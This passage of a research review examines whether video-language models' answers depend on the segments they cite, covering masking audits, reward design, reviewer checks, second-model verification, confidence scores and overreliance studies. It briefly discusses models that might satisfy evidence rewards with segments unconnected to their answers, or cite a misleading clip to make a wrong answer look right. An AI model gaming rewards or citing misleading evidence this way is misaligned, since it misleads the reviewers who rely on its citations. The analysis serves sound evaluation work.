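| Evidence margin | +6.7 | +0.54 | 1.65 |
| Evidence margin and placebo contrast | −3.8 | +2.05 | 0.49 |
| All three terms | +4.4 | +1.63 | 0.01 |

With only the evidence margin, the model reacted strongly to edits anywhere in the video. The contrast reduced this reaction, and the bound removed it.

### Accuracy and dependence compared

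Every model in the next table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1 are public models that other groups trained with overlap rewards. The last two rows come from a matched experiment that trained both models on the same 2,400 labelled events at two frames per second.

| Training | Change in R@0.5, points | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +9.4 | −0.09 |
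| Overlap reward | +13.6 | 0.00 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 |
| Placebo-controlled objective | +4.4 | +1.63 |
| Overlap reward (matched) | +15.9 | +0.04 |
| Overlap reward and placebo-controlled objective (matched) | +15.3 | +0.88 |

To see how much $\Gamma$ varies by chance, Jin and colleagues compared models trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. The 95% intervals reached up to 0.23 from zero, so they count only values farther from zero as effects. None of the accuracy-trained models comes close to this threshold. Training with the placebo-controlled objective produces a $\Gamma$ far above it, and adding that objective to the overlap reward barely reduces accuracy. A second seed of the combined training gave nearly the same result, with a gain of 15.9 points and a $\Gamma$ of +0.92.

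A $\Gamma$ of zero means that training left the model's dependence on the event unchanged, not that the model ignores the event. Of the answers that became correct after training with the overlap reward, 24% stayed correct with the event masked and 88% with the placebo mask, so most of them needed the event. When Jin and colleagues moved the event's frames elsewhere in the video, the three public models followed them 15 to 21 points more often than the starting model did. Training made these models better at finding events, but masking the event reduced their confidence in correct answers no more than it had before training.

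Training with the placebo-controlled objective makes that loss of confidence much larger. For the starting model, the answer's tokens are on average about 16% less probable under the event mask than under the placebo mask. After training, they are about 84% less probable.

Used alone, the objective involves a trade-off between $\Gamma$ and accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1 lowered $\Gamma$ from +2.03 to +1.03 but increased the accuracy gain from 2.1 to 6.7 points. Doubling the number of training events eased the trade-off, giving a $\Gamma$ of +2.78 and an accuracy gain of 8.1 points with $\alpha$ at 0.5. The objective also raised $\Gamma$ when training started from the three public models and from TimeLens-8B, although VideoChat-R1 lost 2.7 points of accuracy.

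### What the models learned to do without the event

Since the objective trains on the quantity that the audit measures, a high $\Gamma$ could reflect a trick that works only in the audit. The models' written answers are a better test. Training made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less accurate when the event was masked, reducing the share of 1,000 events it localised correctly from 17.0% to 8.7%. Its accuracy did not fall when the placebo mask hid other frames instead (54.3% before training and 55.8% after).

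Much of this change comes from the model declining more often to give a time. Among answers that were correct under the placebo mask, the share with no interval under the event mask rose by 21.5 points. Nearly all of the model's $\Gamma$ is on the tokens that frame the answer and determine whether the model gives a time or declines, and only 0.07 is on the times themselves. But declining can't be the whole effect, because VideoChat-R1's answer format doesn't allow it, and that model's $\Gamma$ of about 1.4 is entirely on the times.

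The models might also have learned to detect damage at the times named in the answer, regardless of the query. To test this, Jin and colleagues used videos with two events and scored the first event's interval while asking about the second. In ten of eleven trained models from three of the starting models, the contrast between the two masks reversed relative to the starting model, so the dependence moved to the event in the query. In the versions of VideoChat-R1, the contrast shrank but did not reverse, so these models partly respond to where the edit falls. Editing the frames just before or after the event had almost no added effect. Scrambling patches of the picture, an edit not used in training, still gave a $\Gamma$ of +1.12 or more.

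### A good segment beside an unrelated answer

Rewarding a model for correct segments may teach it to produce a good segment alongside an answer it reached some other way. EG-Reasoner's reward allows this because it adds the scores for evidence and answer, with no penalty if the two are unconnected. A well-formed response gets 1.3 out of 1.6 with perfect evidence and a wrong answer, and 0.4 with a correct answer and useless evidence. SER also adds its rewards together, and its boxes collapsed with no loss of accuracy, which shows how loosely evidence and answers can be connected.

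The closest test on video questions comes from the small models that Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained to cite boxes. These models learned to place boxes fairly well on NExT-QA, but masking the cited boxes changed hardly more answers than a placebo did. That fits the objection, although the models could also have found the same content in other frames.

Some of EG-Reasoner's results suggest a closer connection between its evidence and its answers. Its relaxed accuracy was 6.5 points higher when the same training included the evidence reward. The model also writes its evidence before its answer, so the answer can draw on that evidence. Its answers clearly depend on the video, since relaxed accuracy fell from 42.71% to 9.61% without the video and to 6.77% with an unrelated one.

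None of this shows that the answers come from the cited segments. GPT-4o wrote EG-VQA's answers and evidence from the same timed descriptions, so a model that learns to reproduce the evidence also learns what the answers should contain. The largest gain in accuracy over Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 30 points, on counterfactual questions (from 30.30% to 60.50%), compared with 7 to 12 points on the other types. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had gone differently, which no segment can show directly. Much of that gain may come from learning what such answers are usually like.

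Jin and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the objection either, because in event localisation the segment is the answer, and a model can't pair a good segment with an unrelated answer. It does show that rewarding the right segment need not make a model depend more on that segment, even in this simpler case.

### From localising events to answering questions

The placebo-controlled results above all concern localising events. Jin and colleagues also ran their audit on questions about slide decks, with pages in place of frames. Masking the pages with the evidence raised the loss by 2.00 nats per token for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas masking the same number of other pages raised it by 0.00 and 0.06. So the audit works for question answering, and answers can depend strongly on labelled evidence without special training. The experiment doesn't test the training objective,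 because it used only the starting models.

A version of this objective for VideoQA could mask the labelled segment and penalise the model for staying confident in the correct answer, such as "it fell". On NExT-GQA, this might teach models to ignore valid evidence, because other frames often show the answer too. For example, it would penalise a model that stayed confident after seeing a baby upright and then on the ground in tears. The objective would suit questions for which reviewers have confirmed that no other part of the video gives the answer.

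Masking the labelled segment would also not require the model to cite the evidence it used. The model could base its answer on the fall and still cite the mother's arms. Masking the segment that the model cites would test whether the answer depends on that segment, but it could encourage long citations, since a segment that covers half the video is more likely to include whatever the model used. The reward would also need to limit the length of the cited segment.

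## What a reviewer can conclude from a cited segment

Suppose a reviewer has a 40-minute recording of an equipment room and asks a video-language model who opened a cabinet. The model answers "the technician" and cites 12:10 to 12:40. Those 30 seconds are one eightieth of the recording, so checking only the clip saves nearly all the viewing time.

The reviewer can run four checks, listed here roughly from least to most demanding. Viewing the clip and showing it to a second model require only the recording and the cited times. Rerunning the first model, either without the video or with the clip masked, requires access to that model.

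### Four checks on one answer

If the reviewer watches the clip and sees the technician open the cabinet, the clip supports the answer. But suppose the clip shows a person in blue overalls opening the cabinet, and only a badge visible at minute three identifies this person as the technician. The clip then supports only "the person in overalls opened it", and the reviewer also needs to see the badge. The cabinet might also open at 12:08, just before the clip starts, so the reviewer should be able to extend the clip. *YTCommentQA* (2024), a dataset of questions about instructional videos, had annotators judge whether a snippet near a timestamp contained the answer, and similarly let them lengthen a snippet that ended partway through the answer.

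A reviewer can have a second model answer the question from the clip alone. That model should not see the first model's answer, and it should be allowed to decline. *VideoTemp-o3* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, in which the model must choose one of the answer options, or "None" if the clip doesn't contain enough information. This check takes little compute. Sinha, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEPROVE*, give a figure of about 729 visual tokens per frame for a common type of encoder. At one frame per second, the clip comes to about 22,000 tokens, compared with 1.75 million for the whole recording.

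But the two models receive different frames. If the first model received 128 evenly spaced frames of the recording, only one or two of them came from the cited 30 seconds. The second model may recognise the technician from 30 frames of the clip, even if the first model had too few to do so and guessed.

A reviewer can rerun the first model without the video, which takes little computing. If the model again answers "the technician", it didn't need the video to produce that answer, though it may still have used the video in the original run. A single rerun is weak evidence because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A refusal shows only that the model detected that the video was missing.

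For the last check, the reviewer blacks out the cited clip, from 12:10 to 12:40, and asks the question again, then repeats this with a placebo mask over a different 30 seconds. The experiments described earlier compared flip rates over many answers, but a long recording has room for many placebo masks, so the reviewer can test a single answer. Suppose the answer changes when the cited clip is masked but stays the same under 19 placebo masks at random positions. If the position of the mask made no difference, there would be a 5% chance that the only change in 20 runs fell on the cited clip. The 20 runs would use about 35 million visual tokens at one frame per second.

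### What each result shows

| Result | About the answer | About the model's basis |
|---|---|---|
| The clip shows the technician opening the cabinet | Accept that the technician opened it at least once | Nothing certain, since the model may have found the clip after choosing the answer |
| The clip doesn't show who opens it | Withhold acceptance and look further | Little: the model may have guessed, inferred the answer or cited the wrong time |
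| The clip shows someone else opening it | Reject the answer unless the cabinet was opened more than once | The model probably misread the clip or did not use it |
| A second model answers "the technician" from the clip | Some support, depending on how independent that model is | Nothing |
| A second model can't tell from the clip | Withhold acceptance, or watch the clip | Nothing |
| The first model gives the same answer without the video | Nothing | It could have answered from the wording or from expectation |
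| The first model gives a different answer without the video | Nothing | The video probably influenced the answer |
| Masking the clip changes the answer and placebo masks don't | Nothing by itself | The answer depended on something in those 30 seconds |
| Neither kind of mask changes the answer | Nothing | The model could answer without the clip |
| Both kinds of mask change the answer | Nothing | The answer is unstable, so the test can't show what it rests on |

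Only the checks of the clip's content directly test whether the answer is true. Rerunning the first model can give a clear result without showing whether the answer is true. For example, the clip might show the technician standing beside a cabinet that is already open. If masking the clip changes the answer, the model relied on the clip, but the clip still doesn't show who opened the cabinet.

In that situation the reviewer should not accept the answer yet, but it could still be right. On NExT-GQA, FrozenBiLM answered 68.4% of questions correctly even when its segment missed the labelled evidence. The technician may have opened the cabinet a minute earlier, which the reviewer could check by watching more of the video.

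### Accepting an answer and trusting the model

When a clip supports an answer, the reviewer can accept the answer even if the model never used the clip, because the reviewer is relying on what they saw in it. Similarly, an investigator can rely on a document that proves a claim even if the informant who pointed to it had never read it.

A cited segment that supports the answer is not enough reason to trust the model on clips that nobody watches. Suppose technicians open the cabinet in 90% of the recordings from one site, and someone else opens it in the rest. A model that always answers "the technician", and then looks for the moment when the cabinet opens, is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who watches every clip will accept the correct answers and catch the wrong ones, because those clips show someone else. At a second site, where technicians open the cabinet in only 30% of the recordings,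 the same model is wrong 70% of the time. A reviewer could not have predicted this from the supporting clips at the first site.

A reviewer can estimate the error rate at one site without knowing how the model reaches its answers. If 30 randomly chosen answers are all correct, the error rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence. If 300 are all correct, it is below about 1%. Either estimate applies only to recordings like those in the sample. Evidence that the answers depend on the cited events is some reason to expect the model to do well at a different site, though it could still mistake a nurse in overalls for a technician.

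### Does grounding predict performance on unfamiliar data?

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (March 2026) claimed in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that models whose reasoning steps match the video more closely also keep their performance better on unfamiliar material, such as new object combinations or unseen houses. They had eight models write out their reasoning and used object detectors and similar software to check each step against the video. Across three benchmarks, the step grounding rate, which is the average share of a step's claims that the software could confirm, correlated at 0.83 with how well the models kept their performance.

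The correlation is based on 24 data points, but these come from eight models, each measured three times. The comparison meant to rule out model size as the explanation includes only five models, each with about 7 billion parameters.

The published scores also make it hard to separate grounding from general ability. On STAR, the video question benchmark among the three, the grounding rate and the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar material have a correlation of 0.99 in absolute value, not the reported 0.81. Ordinary accuracy correlates with the loss almost as strongly, at 0.98. Accuracy and the grounding rate also correlate at 0.99, so the better-grounded models on this benchmark are the more accurate ones.

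Rahman and colleagues report that whenever two models were within one point of each other in accuracy, the better-grounded one lost 4% to 7% less. But only two models are that close on STAR, and the one with the higher grounding rate, InternVL2-7B, lost more (8.9 points, compared with 8.6 for Video-LLaVA).

The idea remains plausible, since a model that answers from expectation should do worse where the expectation fails. Testing it would take many models that are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in grounding. A model could also achieve a high step grounding rate by writing steps that match the video, without basing its answer on them. Even a reliable relationship across models would tell the reviewer little about one answer, because the reviewer can't judge from a single supporting clip how often a model's citations are good.

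### Claims that no single segment can settle

A short clip can show that something happened, but it can't establish that something never happened during the entire recording. If the model answers "nobody entered the room" and cites 30 seconds of an empty room, the clip would look the same whether or not someone came in later. One clip of a visitor would refute the answer. The model may not have had enough evidence either. With 128 evenly spaced frames, the frames are about 19 seconds apart, so someone who crosses the room in eight seconds has only a 43% chance of appearing in one.

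If three clips show the cabinet being opened on separate occasions, the reviewer can conclude that it was opened at least three times. To accept a count of "exactly three", the reviewer must also know that nobody opened it in the remaining footage. To check a comparison such as "the technician spent more time at the cabinet than anyone else", the reviewer needs everyone's total time, which no single clip shows.

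Footage outside a clip can change the answer that the clip seems to support. Suppose the clip at 12:10 shows the technician opening the cabinet, as the model claims. If a nurse also opens it at 31:00, the answer "the technician" is true but incomplete. If the question was who opened it first and a nurse opened it at 4:00, the answer is wrong.

For such questions, the reviewer can ask for every moment when anyone touches the cabinet and check each one. This makes a missed opening less likely, but the list may still be incomplete. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their system. It assumes that a few short windows contain the relevant evidence, but questions about a scene over very long intervals may require evidence from more of the video.

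### When the reviewer can't watch the clip

A reviewer with thousands of answers a day to check may have to accept a second model's judgement of each clip. In *TIMEPROVE*, lightweight models first propose answers with evidence windows, and a larger vision-language model judges whether each clip supports the proposed answer. If it rejects one proposal, it moves on to the next.

The best version answered 45.1% of the questions correctly on OpenTSUBench, a benchmark of household videos that average 21 minutes. GPT-4o alone answered 23.8% correctly. Checking short clips seems useful, but more than half of the final answers were still wrong. Checking one proposed clip after another also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts one in ten unsupported clips, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 41% chance of accepting at least one of five unsupported clips.

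Mistakes are especially hard to catch when both models have the same expectations. If the clip shows only a blurred figure at the cabinet, both may say "the technician" because technicians usually open equipment cabinets. Suppose the first model is right 80% of the time, and the second model gives the same answer in 90% of those cases. Let $s$ be the probability that the second model repeats the first model's answer when that answer is wrong. Then

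$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2\,s}$$

If $s$ is 0.1, agreement raises the probability that the answer is correct from 80% to 97%. If $s$ is 0.6, the probability rises only to 86%, and if $s$ is 0.9, it stays at 80%. Two models from different companies may still have a high $s$, since they may have learned the same expectations from similar data.

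The reviewer can check how much weight to give the second model's agreement by showing that model clips from elsewhere in the recording. If it also answers "the technician" when nobody is near the cabinet, its agreement is weak evidence that the cited segment supports the answer. The reviewer can also show it recordings in which a nurse opens the cabinet, to see whether its answer changes. These tests are more informative than asking the model to explain its answer.

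An experiment on text suggests that such explanations can make errors harder to catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI-generated answers about science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants who saw an explanation written by a language model were less likely to detect the errors. The researchers had asked that model to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of persuasive justifications, but it is weaker evidence about a checker that has to answer without knowing the first model's answer.

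### Stated confidence

The first model's own confidence could be a substitute that takes less computation. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, January 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 NExT-QA questions. The model gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the system accepted only answers above a threshold. When it accepted nearly every answer, 23.6% were wrong. With a threshold of 0.71, it accepted 63.7% of answers, and 9.4% of those were wrong.

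Ortiz then withheld half of each video. All values in the table, including confidence, are percentages. The last two columns use the 0.71 threshold.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video | 76.4 | 81.8 | 63.7 | 9.4 |
| First half only | 74.3 | 79.2 | 52.3 | 8.9 |
| Second half only | 74.7 | 80.0 | 51.7 | 10.3 |

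Confidence and accuracy both barely changed. Ortiz concludes from the stable confidence that the model fails to detect when its evidence is insufficient, but confidence was about five points too high in all three conditions, so losing half of the video did not make it a worse guide to accuracy. The threshold kept the error rate near 9% or 10% by accepting fewer answers. In one of Ortiz's examples of overconfidence, from a run with fewer frames, the model gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70, which the 0.71 threshold would have rejected.

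The result is less favourable for the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. In a separate run with a simpler prompt, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% with only the first half of each video and 78.7% with only the second. The average probability stayed between 0.86 and 0.87, so the model's overconfidence grew from about five percentage points to between eight and nine. With 300 questions, some of this could be chance. The half-video runs also used six frames instead of the usual 15 to 18, so they don't isolate the effect of the missing half.

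In the cabinet case, the model's stated confidence can help the reviewer decide which clips to watch first if someone has checked it against known answers on similar recordings, but it can't replace watching them. A model that has learned to associate technicians with opening cabinets may answer "the technician" with a confidence of 0.9 without visual evidence of the opening. Such answers may be right about 90% of the time, but the reviewer can't tell from the score whether this recording is one of the exceptions.

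### Whether timestamps help people catch wrong answers

The closest user study, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), used an older system that recognised cooking activities. Participants recruited online answered 20 yes-or-no questions about videos, such as whether a person had cut an orange on a plate. Most saw the system's answers, 16 of which were correct. Some of these participants also saw highlighted segments under the video's progress bar and scores for the detected actions, objects and locations. The highlights and scores matched the question for one group and came from different questions for another.

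People with matching highlights made fewer errors and worked faster than people who saw only the system's answer. Mismatched highlights led to more errors than no highlights. They also made people agree with the system less often, although its answers were the same, so people were probably rejecting correct answers. In grounded VideoQA, correct answers often come with bad segments, so a reviewer who treats a bad segment as proof of a wrong answer will reject many correct ones.

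The study by Nourani and colleagues doesn't establish that timestamps help people catch wrong answers. The highlights always came with the scores, so the effect of the highlights alone is unknown. The researchers also report errors and agreement over all 20 questions, not separately for the four that the system got wrong, so matching highlights may have helped mainly by making people accept more of the correct answers.

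More recent evidence shows that accuracy depends heavily on whether people watch the right moment. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about news and history videos of up to five minutes. Some participants had an AI assistant, and some of these assistants switched to plausible false answers in the last of three rounds. In that round, people given false answers were right only about 20% of the time if they had not watched the part with the answer. If they had watched it, their accuracy was only 5 to 9 percentage points below that of people without an assistant. Participants chose what to watch, so some of the difference may arise because careful people were more likely to watch the relevant part.

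Few people checked what the assistant told them. When the assistant gave false answers, only about 14% to 16% of responses came from people who asked it and then watched the relevant part of the video. People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so it did not indicate when they had been given a false answer. A correct timestamp would make checking easier, but Møller and colleagues did not compare answers with and without timestamps, so it is unclear how many more people would check.

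The text experiment by Irons and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. People who saw three relevant paragraphs judged answers about as well as people who saw the full article, and did so faster. But separate software chose those paragraphs by matching words, whereas a cited segment is chosen by the model under review. That model can choose a moment that makes a wrong answer look right, such as the technician closing a cabinet that the nurse had opened.
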